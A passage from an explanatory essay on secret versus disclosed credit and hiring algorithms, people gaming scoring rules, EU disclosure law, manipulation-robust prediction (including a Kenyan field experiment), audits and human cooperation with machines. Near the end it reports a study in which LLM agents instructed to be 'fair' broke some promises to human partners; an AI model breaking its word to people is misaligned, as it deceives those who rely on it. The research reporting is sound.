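| Total output | 640 | 1,000 |
| Total wages | 500 | 500 |
| Employer's profit | 140 | 500 |
| Applicants' wages minus education costs | 500 | 250 |

Under the secret rule, able applicants have little reason to study, because wearing glasses gets most of them hired. Once the rule is published and everyone wears glasses, able applicants have to study to stand out. Less able applicants don't study, because education would cost them more than the wage. The employer's profit more than triples, while applicants as a group end up with half as much. Wang and colleagues find that applicants usually lose when the employer gains from publishing, although both can gain in some cases.

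The employer's gain depends on how much education costs and how much it adds to output. If it cost able people 8 and the others 9, everyone would study once the rule was public, and the employer could no longer tell the two groups apart. It would hire all 100 and earn 200, still more than 140. But if education added only 3 to each worker's output, the employer would earn 100 and do better to keep its rule secret. If education cost able people only 1, they would study even under the secret rule, and publishing it would change nothing.

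Wang and colleagues' model suggests that a lender would benefit most from disclosing its rule if the rule rewarded something that makes people better borrowers, such as paying off debts. They did not test the model on real applicants.

### How much can applicants change?

Cofone and Strandburg argued in 2019 that institutions exaggerate the threat of gaming. Disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the algorithm relies on features loosely tied to the quality it is supposed to measure, people can change those features, a better decision is worth the effort or expense of changing them, and the change does not make people more deserving of that decision.

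Much of what an institution could disclose fails at least one of these conditions. A prisoner who learns that a parole model predicts rearrest cannot change what it predicts, but he can argue that rearrest is a poor measure of violence. A short applicant who learns that an employer prefers tall people for stocking shelves cannot grow, but she can point out that the lower shelves need stocking too. Even when people can change a feature, gaming it may do them more harm than good. Drug smugglers may buy plane tickets at the last minute in cash because this leaves fewer records, and they would lose that protection if they booked two weeks ahead by credit card to look innocent.

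Cofone and Strandburg add that algorithms with many features are harder to game, because a person may have to change several of them together. This is a good argument against keeping everything secret, but they underestimate some kinds of gaming. They think falsified data will rarely be a problem, because decision-makers can get data from third parties instead of the people being judged. In Colombia, however, officials seem to have falsified many of the answers used to calculate the poverty score. New tools can also do the difficult work for applicants, as ChatGPT did for freelancers writing proposals.

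### What secrecy hides about the decision-maker

An institution may also have reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with gaming. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats institutions that make important decisions as agents of the public. They know more than the public about how well they do the job, and secrecy can hide bias, careless design or a failure to invest in accuracy. For example, officials may worry more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining several who would not have reoffended, because the public notices the first mistake and rarely hears about the others. Institutions with something to hide have an incentive to overstate the danger of gaming.

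Cofone and Strandburg propose that institutions disclose information in stages rather than publish everything, starting with how decisions are distributed across social groups and how often the system makes each kind of error. A lender might report that, in its test data, it would have refused 10% of reliable borrowers in one group and 25% in another. No applicant could use these figures to raise her score, but a regulator could ask the lender to justify the difference. If the lender had no good explanation, it would have to disclose more, such as a general description of its method or details of its data, code or model. It could show the most sensitive details to an oversight body without publishing them.

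How much an institution should disclose depends partly on how accurate its system is. A very accurate system is usually hard to game, so there is little reason to hide it. A very inaccurate one has little accuracy to protect, and the public needs to know about its failings. The difficult cases are the systems in between. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret rule that people could game is sometimes the best option, when a better one would be too difficult or expensive to build.

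Cofone and Strandburg's first stage would not necessarily reveal a time paradox, because institutions often have to calculate error rates from training or test data collected before deployment. To reveal one, a lender would need to publish new error rates after deployment. They acknowledge that error rates can be imprecise or unknown, but argue that an institution that cannot produce any fails a minimum standard.

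### Can a lender keep the secret?

A lender's employees and software suppliers know that it uses an algorithm. If 200 people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that at least one does so in the first year is 87%.

The three secrets differ in how easily an institution can recover from a leak. The fact that an algorithm decides is easy to leak, and the lender cannot make it untrue without giving up the algorithm. But the lender can change leaked weights. Wang and colleagues note that Google keeps modifying its secret search ranking to stop people gaming it. According to research cited in Cofone and Strandburg's 2026 article, Uber drivers shared ways to game the company's system in online communities, and Uber updated the system to close the loopholes. However, frequent changes also make honest people's knowledge out of date, which matters if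 good borrowers need to know the mark to reach it.

Outsiders can also work out a rule without a leak. Ghalme and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company.

A leak might not ruin the lender, because people who only suspect an algorithm may behave as if a person were deciding, as they did in Dvorak and colleagues' games. Proof that the lender had lied could do much more harm, because borrowers might stop believing it even when it truthfully told them that an officer had decided. Suppose 60% of them then suspected an algorithm in every case and repaid as if one had decided. Repayment of loans approved by officers would fall from 90% to 78%, below the 80% the lender needs to break even, so bringing the officers back would no longer solve the problem.

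### Is it wrong to hide who decides?

Keeping an algorithm secret might wrong people even if the secret never leaked. Some borrowers may repay partly because they think a person took a chance on them. A lender that doesn't correct them profits from a belief it knows is false. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such cases: an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle cannot be made public.

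The test distinguishes secrets that a lender can admit to keeping from those it can't. A lender can announce that it keeps its model's weights secret to prevent gaming, and the secrecy will still work, just as students can know that an exam's questions are secret. But it can't announce that it lets borrowers believe a person makes the decisions, because borrowers would then stop believing it.

A defender of secrecy could reply that a borrower owes the same sum under the same contract whether an officer or an algorithm approved the loan. Even if learning about the algorithm would make her less willing to repay, it would give her no good reason to default. This is a serious argument, but it justifies silence better than it justifies falsely stating that an officer approved the loan. It is also weaker when people could use the information to protect themselves. For example, a defendant who does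 not know that a judge saw a risk score cannot point out that the score counted somebody else's arrest.

A lender could instead announce that an algorithm makes some of its decisions, without saying which. This would pass Kant's test, because everyone would know the policy. If borrowers in doubt behaved like the players in Dvorak and colleagues' games, it would also preserve most of their trust. But a refused applicant still would not know whether to challenge an officer's judgement or an algorithm's data.

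### What the law requires

European law limits all three secrets. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to, but in those two cases the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 15 entitles people to know whether an organisation makes such decisions about them, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

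The Court explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company carrying out the check had used her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

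The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most credit scoring of individuals and many recruitment tools. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them. A lender would have to disclose that it used an algorithm even if an officer had the final say. Separate rules apply to law enforcement. The disclosure duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

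Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people, such as automated interviewers and debt collectors, so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 gives people adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is not in the chapter with the postponed duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

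The United States has no equivalent general rule. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) note that US credit law entitles applicants to some information about why a lender refused them, but that employment and housing law does not require decision-makers to disclose their criteria.

From December 2027, a lender in the EU will therefore be unable to prevent a loss of trust by hiding its credit-scoring algorithm. It may still be able to keep the exact weights secret, but its explanations could reveal part of the rule. If it tells a refused applicant that 20 more points would have got her the loan, she can work out the pass mark and tell her friends. This would harm a lender with a pass mark of 600 that relied on secrecy to prevent gaming, but it would benefit a lender with a pass mark of 620, because good borrowers would know how far to raise their scores.

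## Can a model be trained to anticipate the response?

A lender that has to disclose its algorithm can still look for one that makes good decisions after borrowers have reacted to it, but to do so it needs to know something about how they will react. Lenders that know nothing about this usually just retrain the algorithm.

### Retraining

Retraining is the main remedy for this kind of distribution shift, according to Fybish and Susnjak. Every few months, the lender replaces its model with one fitted to recent records. The lender can do this without knowing why people changed their behaviour, but it has to wait for the records.

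How soon a model can be retrained depends on what has changed. Suppose a hospital's triage system alters which patients come in, but the same symptoms still point to the same illnesses. Fybish and Susnjak call this a covariate shift. The hospital can retrain at once by giving more weight to old cases that resemble its new patients. In a concept shift, the link between features and outcomes changes, as when borrowers with the same profile start repaying 70% of the time instead of 90%. Old outcomes become misleading, and new ones take time to arrive. If the lender's loans run for a year and it makes 10,000 of them before the first falls due, it will lose 125,000 on loans it made before the problem appeared in its records.

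Retraining may also never settle, even if people respond predictably to every rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a decision-maker who scores people on three behaviours. One behaviour predicts the right decision best but is the easiest to change. Half the people can change their behaviour ten times as easily as the rest.

| Rule | Average squared error on the records used to build it | Average squared error once people respond |
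|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After one retraining | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After two retrainings | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| After 1,000 retrainings | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Rule that anticipates the response | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The standard rule gives most weight to the behaviour that is easiest to change, so people inflate it. In the new records that behaviour predicts little, so the retrained rule gives it almost no weight. People then stop inflating it, and it becomes predictive again. Every retrained rule looks accurate until people respond to it. The researchers chose values that let manipulation do a lot of damage, so the size of the errors is not typical. The rule in the last row fits the old records worse, but its error hardly changes after deployment.

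### Measuring the response and then optimising

In the earlier credit-limit example, the lender sets credit limits θ above its standard limit, and customers' mean return is 0.3 + 0.25θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.4, where the lender gains 0.08, although it would gain 0.09 at θ = 0.6. To find the better value, the lender has to learn how returns change with the limit.

In a two-stage method, the lender measures the response before choosing a model. It gives one random group of customers the standard limit and another a limit of 0.4, and observes mean returns of 0.3 and 0.4. A straight line through these two points has a slope of 0.25. Putting this line into the lender's formula for the gain gives a best limit of 0.6.

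A small error in the estimate can undo the benefit. If chance raised the second group's mean return from 0.40 to 0.44, the lender would estimate a slope of 0.35 and choose θ = 1. It would then gain only 0.05, less than if it had kept retraining. The straight line is also an assumption. If more credit improved returns only up to a limit of 0.4, the lender would gain 0.06 at θ = 0.6.

A gradient method needs only the slope near the current model. Write *m* for the mean return at the current limit. A small increase in θ then changes the gain at this rate:

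(*m* − θ) + θ × (slope of *m*)

The part in the first brackets is the effect if customers do not react, and retraining takes only this into account. It is zero at θ = 0.4, so retraining stops there. The second part is the effect of customers' reactions, which is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so the lender should raise the limit. If the lender raises θ by the whole rate each time, θ moves to 0.5, 0.55 and 0.575, and approaches 0.6.

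At each step, the lender has to deploy another model and wait for outcomes. The lender also has to estimate the slope from models that differ only slightly. Mean returns at limits of 0.3 and 0.4 differ by 0.025, and an error of 0.01 in that difference would change the estimated slope by 0.1. The method can also stop at a model that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that step-by-step procedures are guaranteed to find the optimal model only if the performative risk is convex, which rules out such stopping points.

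### Including the cost of manipulation

A credit score may use dozens of features, and no lender can try every combination of weights. A lender needs fewer trials if it has a theory of how people respond. Björkegren and colleagues assume that people compare the reward for changing a behaviour with the effort it takes. Suppose each extra phone call is worth β to a customer, and making *d* extra calls takes her *cd*²/2 in effort. She stops when another call would take more effort than it is worth, which happens at *d* = β/*c*. Once the lender knows *c* for each behaviour, it can predict the response to weights it has never used.

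A standard method chooses a constant α and a weight β that minimise the average of (*y* − α − β*x*)², where *x* is a person's recorded behaviour and *y* is the right decision. Björkegren and colleagues replace the recorded behaviour with the behaviour that the rule itself would produce. Their "strategy-robust" method minimises:

average of (*y* − α − β(*x* + β/*c*))²

Suppose, for example, that the number of calls and creditworthiness are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and that calls predict creditworthiness perfectly until the lender rewards them. Half of the customers cannot change how many calls they make. For the other half, *c* is 0.5, so they add two units of calls for each unit of weight.

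| How the lender chooses the weight on calls | Weight | Average squared error once customers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 1 | 2.00 |
| Repeated retraining | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Strategy-robust method | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Same decision for everyone | 0 | 1.00 |

If all customers added the same number of calls, the lender could subtract a constant from every score and leave the weight at 1. But customers differ, so the lender cannot tell whether someone makes many calls because she is creditworthy or because she finds it easy to make more. A lower weight makes the score depend less on calls and gives customers less reason to inflate them. Retraining settles on too high a weight because it does not account for the second benefit.

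The best weight on an easily changed behaviour is not always lower. If creditworthy people find the behaviour easier to change than others do, the change itself is a sign of creditworthiness, as with Spence's signals, and the method tends to raise the weight.

### The Kenyan experiment

Björkegren and colleagues know of no earlier work that built such a rule from data and tested it on people who could manipulate it. They ran their test in Nairobi in 2019 and January 2020. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that calculate a credit score from how they use their phones, and some people have learned to exploit these scores. Bloomberg reported that one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

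The researchers built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls, texts and battery charges. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app set weekly "challenges" with cash rewards instead.

In control weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones, so the researchers could record their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Some participants instead lost money for each call or text, and they responded less strongly to these penalties than to rewards. Because the rates were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the reward and calculate the cost of each change.

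Texts were the easiest to manipulate. The researchers estimated that a reward of 1 cent each would produce about 29 extra outgoing texts a week, but only about two extra outgoing calls. Incoming calls were even harder to increase. People who rated their technical skills as advanced found manipulation 9% easier on average. Differences that the researchers could not explain were larger. A person at the 90th percentile of ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as a person at the 10th.

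The researchers then built two rules for predicting each of several characteristics, such as income and intelligence. They built the standard rule with LASSO, a common method that drops weakly predictive features. The strategy-robust rule also took into account the estimated difficulty of manipulating each feature. Each rule used at most three features, so that participants could read it on a small screen. The standard income rule used the numbers of texts sent, texts received and calls made. The robust rule gave less weight to texts sent and replaced texts received with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

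In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed, for instance, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned the characteristic, the rule, and whether participants could see the rule. When the rule was secret, participants knew only which characteristic to imitate. When it was public, they also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour. One formula started at 200 shillings, added 5 for every 10 calls made, and deducted 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 evening texts.

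The researchers measured how far each payment was from the correct one for the person's true characteristic. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Secret rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Public rule, as the researchers' model predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |
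| Public rule, in the experiment | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Compared with the standard rule, the robust rule was slightly less accurate when nobody had a reason to manipulate it and about 11% more accurate when both were public. When both were secret, the difference was too small to be clear. Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The public robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule. For income alone, the public robust rule also had a smaller error than the public standard rule (3.48 against 3.68), but this comparison used only 164 weekly observations, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

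The model correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better when the rules were public, but it greatly overestimated the damage to the standard rule. Participants evidently manipulated the rule less, or less effectively, than the model assumed. A lender that relied on the model alone might therefore give up too much accuracy to guard against manipulation.

In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough on them to compare. They acknowledge that such characteristics tend to be more sensitive to manipulation, so the robust method may bring smaller gains elsewhere.

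Both public rules were probably also too inaccurate to use. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, and a rule that predicts so little has an error only about 1.5% smaller than paying everyone the same amount. Some other characteristics, such as an index of phone activity, were probably easier to predict. But by a rough calculation, phone use would have had to explain about a fifth of the variation in a typical characteristic for the public robust rule to beat equal payments. A lender might do better to drop such a weak score than to protect it.

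The experiment also tested only gaming, since sending fewer texts does not raise anyone's income. If a rule rewarded borrowers for paying off debts, the lender would also have to estimate how much more reliably they would repay afterwards.

### What if the lender doesn't know the costs?

A lender may not have time for months of randomised rewards, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to such rewards. The predicted costs of changing behaviour were generally too low, and their correlation with the measured costs was only 0.30. In simulations, a rule for income based on these guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement possible with measured costs, but a rule for intelligence based on them brought no improvement. Knowing roughly which behaviours are easy to change may therefore be enough, but the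 evidence is weak because the guesses helped in only one of the two cases.

A developer could avoid estimating how hard each feature is to manipulate by leaving out every feature that looks easy to change. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, an earlier version of the Kenyan paper by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), compares this approach with the robust method in simulations. Dropping features made the rules harder to manipulate but often lost useful information. For example, a phone's average battery level was among the best predictors but very easy to change.

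The earlier version also simulates repeated retraining with the costs measured in Kenya. The retrained rules improved for about four rounds and came close to the robust rule, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rules ended up less accurate than before any retraining. A lender could not tell in advance when to stop retraining.

Estimates of how hard a behaviour is to manipulate also go out of date. If a new service let people send texts automatically, the Kenyan estimates would understate how easily they could manipulate their texting, and the lender would have to repeat the experiment. Similarly, employers could no longer judge cover letters by the old standard after ChatGPT was released.

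### Forecasts that depend on what happens next

The methods so far require an estimate of how people respond to a model. If a prediction affects the outcome only through a decision, the forecaster can instead make a separate prediction for each possible decision.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. A large outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. No single number can be a correct forecast, because any forecast above 50% leads to few cases and any forecast of 50% or less leads to many.

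A forecast can remain correct after people respond to it if it gives a separate probability for each possible response. For example, a forecaster might say that the chance of many cases of a disease is 100% without social distancing and 0% with it. If the government then chooses distancing and few people fall ill, the forecast was right. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of future pollution.

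The same approach helps the lender that could never predict repayment correctly because it used the algorithm only when predicted repayment was at least 80%. The forecast "90% if an officer decides and 70% if a known algorithm decides" is correct whichever the lender chooses. The lender still has to find the 70% figure elsewhere, because the officers' files do not contain it.

A conditional forecast can fail if it influences the outcome other than through its condition. If the lender told borrowers that people like them repay only 70% of the time when an algorithm decides, some might take this as permission to default. Repayment would then depend on the forecast as well as on who decides. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every route by which the forecast could affect the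 outcome.

If loan officers charged high interest rates mainly to borrowers they already distrusted, past records can mislead a forecaster about the effect of the rate, as they can about a medical treatment. To estimate that effect, the lender needs randomised rates or data on whatever made the officers suspicious.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can also give them a reason to lie. Suppose the true chance of many cases is 90% without distancing and 40% with it, and the government chooses whichever option has the lower forecast. It then fines the forecaster the squared difference between her forecast for that option and the outcome, counting many cases as 1 and few as 0. If she is honest, the government chooses distancing and her average fine is 0.24. If she falsely says that the chance with distancing is 95%, the government chooses no distancing. Her average fine falls to 0.09, because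 her 90% forecast for that option is correct and the outcome is less uncertain. The government can't check her false forecast against an outcome because it never tries distancing.

A lender that chooses models only by their accuracy on approved loans creates a similar problem. If a model wrongly predicts 60% repayment for a group whose repayment is hard to predict, the lender will reject that group, leaving it out of the records, and the model's measured accuracy will improve.

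Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot generally prevent this when forecasts affect outcomes. One solution they propose is to reward the forecaster for good results as well as for accuracy. If she also earned 1 whenever there were few cases, she would average 0.36 by being honest and only 0.01 by telling the lie. Another is a score that estimates only the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities, which removes the advantage of steering the government towards an outcome that is easier to predict.

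### Adding beliefs about who decides

A trust-based response does not depend on the model's weights, so most of these methods would miss it. A two-stage or gradient method that compares only algorithms will estimate a slope of zero. The Kenyan method also predicts no change in behaviour when every weight is zero. Retraining would reveal the lower repayment rate, but only after the lender had lost money. A conditional forecast can account for the response from the start if the condition includes what borrowers believe about who decides.

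The Kenyan experiment could not measure a loss of trust because participants knew every week that an app was recording their behaviour, so the control weeks already included any reaction to being observed by a machine. This helps a lender that will use the same app, because it develops its model under conditions close to those of deployment. A lender whose records come from loan officers would also need to account for how people change their behaviour when they believe a machine is observing them.

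A possible starting point is the more general model in the earlier version of the paper, in which people respond to the rule they believe is in use, which may differ from the real one. In the experiment, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded when participants could see the rule, but only about 39% were when it was secret. Many of these estimates were imprecise, but it is clear that people who had to guess the rule often guessed wrong.

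To include trust, one could add a variable *b* for how strongly a person believes that an algorithm decides, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (certain):

behaviour = *x* + *b*δ + β̃/*c*

outcome = *y* + *b*τ

Here β̃ is the weight that the person believes the algorithm gives to the behaviour, δ is the effect of the belief itself on her behaviour, and τ is the effect of the belief itself on the outcome. In the lending example, τ is −20 percentage points. For job applicants who present themselves as more analytical to any algorithm, δ would be positive. But that response partly reflects their guess about the rule, so an analyst would have to avoid counting it again in β̃.

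The Chinese debt-collection experiment suggests that τ varies between borrowers, because an AI caller lost the lender less money on those with high credit scores. If it does, the lender can't just lower all its predictions by the same amount. In the earlier example, salaried borrowers repay 95% of the time whoever decides, while repayment by self-employed borrowers falls from 85% to 70% under a known algorithm. The prediction for the self-employed becomes 85 − 15*b*, which drops below the break-even rate of 80% once *b* exceeds one third. The lender should then refuse them but keep lending to salaried borrowers.

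The formula also assumes that half as much belief has half the effect. In Dvorak and colleagues' games, people who suspected ChatGPT was involved behaved as they did towards a human. If borrowers are similar, repayment by the self-employed will stay near 85% while they suspect an algorithm, and fall only once they know. The lender would have to measure repayment at several levels of belief to find out which pattern holds.

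Disclosure makes this easier. Once the lender tells every borrower that an algorithm decides, and they read and believe it, *b* stays close to 1, so the lender no longer has to track rumours or survey borrowers about their suspicions. It still has to estimate τ for each group, which it can do by randomly varying what it tells borrowers about who decides.

Even with the right values of *b* and τ, the lender can recover the lost repayments only if its search covers the choice between officer and algorithm as well as the weights, and accounts for the cost of the officer's time.

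## What can be changed besides the model?

Even if a lender chooses its weights well, applicants may still fake whatever raises their scores, and borrowers may feel no obligation to a machine. The lender can respond by making honest effort benefit applicants more than faking does, and by changing how borrowers encounter the algorithm.

### Making real improvement pay

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out which kinds of effort a rule can bring about. In their main example, a teacher grades students on an exam and on homework. The teacher wants them to study, but they can also cheat on the exam or copy the homework from the internet. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the exam, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. Studying is then the slower way to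 raise either score, but the teacher can still make it the best way to raise the grade:

| Weight on the exam | Gain from an hour of studying | Gain from an hour of cheating | Gain from an hour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If each hour spent on an activity adds as many points as the last, studying raises the grade most at any exam weight between one third and two thirds. A student who learns nothing needs 80 minutes to match an hour of studying, 40 for cheating and 40 for copying. If studying added only 1 point to each score, 20 minutes of each would be enough, and no weights would make students study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same comparison determines in general whether weights can encourage a given kind of effort. They also prove that if any rule that rewards higher scores can produce a certain mix of efforts, a weighted sum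 of the scores can too.

A lender could look for features that all improve when a borrower makes one real change. Paying off a debt, for example, lowers what a borrower owes and leaves her more spare income each month, whereas an applicant who wanted to fake both would have to fake each one separately. A badly chosen feature can discourage useful behaviour. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a concern raised by the writer Virginia Eubanks that families may avoid food stamps and public housing if a child welfare tool treats using them as a sign of risk.

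The teacher and the students both have to know how much each activity raises each score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who do not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect their features. A borrower who doesn't realise that paying off one debt improves two features may still choose to game the rule.

A lender cannot learn from its records alone which features to reward. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule improves the applicants. If good programmers are just more likely to contribute, applicants will add contributions without gaining any skill. The company's past records could look the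 same in both cases. Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the change in average quality after people respond to the rule, and prove that finding rules that produce improvement is as hard as discovering which variables cause which. The company could learn more by paying a random half of a group of programmers to contribute for six months and then testing everyone's skills.

A feature can encourage people to improve a quality without causing that quality. A high exam score doesn't give a student knowledge, but an exam still encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to get a high score. The effect depends on how people choose to raise the feature, which depends on how easy each method is for them.

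### Checking what people report

A lender can also make faking riskier by checking some of the information that applicants give. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) treats such checks as a second tool alongside the scoring rule. In the paper's example, acceptance is worth 1 to a rejected applicant. She can pass by earning a credential, which reduces that benefit by 0.6, by inflating her income, which reduces it by 0.3, or by misreporting her assets, which reduces it by 0.2. If the lender catches her faking, she ends up 2 worse off than if she had been accepted.

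| Chance of detection | Cost of misreporting assets, including the risk | Cost of inflating income, including the risk | Cost of earning the credential | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Misreports her assets |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Earns the credential |

A 20% chance of detection would be enough to raise the cost of misreporting assets to 0.6, removing any advantage from doing so. The lender could then keep using a feature that predicts repayment well but is easy to fake, instead of reducing its weight.

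Checks could also spare good borrowers the cost of a higher pass mark. In the earlier example, a loan is worth 20 to an applicant, raising a score costs 1 a point, and a mark of 620 keeps out fakers but costs qualified applicants an average of 2.10. Suppose the lender keeps its mark at 600, catches one faker in five, refuses them the loan and charges them 80. A faker then has a four-in-five chance of gaining 20 and a one-in-five chance of losing 80, so the average gain is zero before subtracting the cost of raising the score. Nobody fakes, and qualified applicants pass without extra effort.

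However, checks can lead to false accusations. If the lender wrongly accuses 1% of qualified applicants, each person accused loses a loan worth 20 and pays a penalty of 80, an average loss of 1 per qualified applicant. If it wrongly accuses more than 2.1%, the checks cost qualified applicants more than the higher mark would. Since nobody fakes any more, everyone the lender punishes is innocent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the best amount of checking is the least that deters faking. They also show that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more checks with milder penalties.

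Lying is harder to deter when an institution can accept only a fixed number of people. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that the best audit policy is simple if the institution accepts everyone above a threshold, but that a good policy is much harder to find if it accepts only the highest scorers. When places are limited, whether a lie helps someone depends on what everyone else reports.

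These models assume that applicants know the chance of detection and factor it into their decisions. Checks also need an independent inspector. In Colombia, where municipal officials appear to have falsified poverty scores themselves, checks by the same officials would have achieved little.

### Telling people the truth about the machine

Correcting people's beliefs about what an algorithm rewards can change how they present themselves, as it did in Goergen and colleagues' writing exercises. Anne-Kathrin Klesse, one of the researchers, advises employers in an article from Rotterdam School of Management (2025) to state the criteria their AI uses and to check regularly whether applicants' behaviour has changed. But the exercises asked people to argue against their own assumptions, which is different from publishing criteria. If an employer's algorithm does favour analytical people, saying so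 would give applicants more reason to exaggerate how analytical they are.

Once a borrower has her loan, it may matter more who gets the money she repays. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an experiment that varied this with 1,198 people in the United States. Participants chose between splits of money that favoured themselves or their partner, and some did so after the partner had moved first. The partner was either a person or a machine, and the researchers told different groups different things about what happened to the machine's earnings.

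| Partner, and who received its earnings | Share of participants who shared |
|---|---|
| A person | 30% |
| A machine, for another participant | 24% |
| A machine, for its programmer | 24% |
| A machine that kept them | 13% |
| A machine, for nobody | 9% |
| A machine, with no information given | 14% |

Telling participants that a human would benefit closed about three-fifths of the gap between how they treated a person and how they treated a machine when told nothing about who benefited. If the same proportion held for the lender's borrowers, repayment under the algorithm would rise from 70% to about 82%, and the average loan would earn 2.5 instead of losing 12.5. This is an optimistic guess, because the participants were giving away money from an experiment. Part of the gap remained, as Dvorak and colleagues' trust game would suggest.

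People who weren't told who gets a machine's earnings seem to have formed self-serving beliefs about it. von Schenk and colleagues concluded this after comparing participants' answers with those from a follow-up survey. A credit union could truthfully tell borrowers that their repayments fund other members' loans, which is more appealing than hearing that they profit distant investors.

How the machine behaves can matter as much. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with other people or with AI agents built on large language models. Players exchanged messages before each round, and those in the main experiment knew whether their partner was a machine. The researchers instructed some agents to be selfish, some to help their partner, and others to be fair, balancing the common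 interest with their own but slightly favouring the latter. People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with the helpful agents, by about half a standard deviation, and less still with the selfish ones. The main results were the same when participants did not know what kind of partner they had, so the differences between agents came largely from what the agents wrote and did.

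The Chinese lender's AI caller, which sorted replies into seven types, could not have held such a conversation. A better caller might therefore recover some of the missing repayments without hiding that it is an AI. But debt collectors depend on promises, and although participants agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often than with people, they broke their promises to those agents more often. The fair agents also broke some of their own promises, which a lender should not imitate.

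Incentives may help where goodwill is missing. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and Punishments Help Humans Overcome Biases Against Cooperation Partners*, ran a game in which nearly 2,000 participants could contribute to a common pool. Rewards and punishments from other players each increased cooperation with partners participants believed were machines, but only the two together removed the gap in cooperation between supposed machines and supposed humans. A lender could similarly combine late fees with a discount for paying on time. It is uncertain whether this would work, because the rewards and punishments in the game came from fellow players.

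Asking borrowers how they feel about a machine is a poor substitute for such experiments. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* describes a study in 11 European countries in which people reacted to scripted calls from a human or an AI voice assistant. Feeling less judged may make a call more pleasant, but the Chinese borrowers, who had real debts, paid the AI less.

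### A say and an appeal

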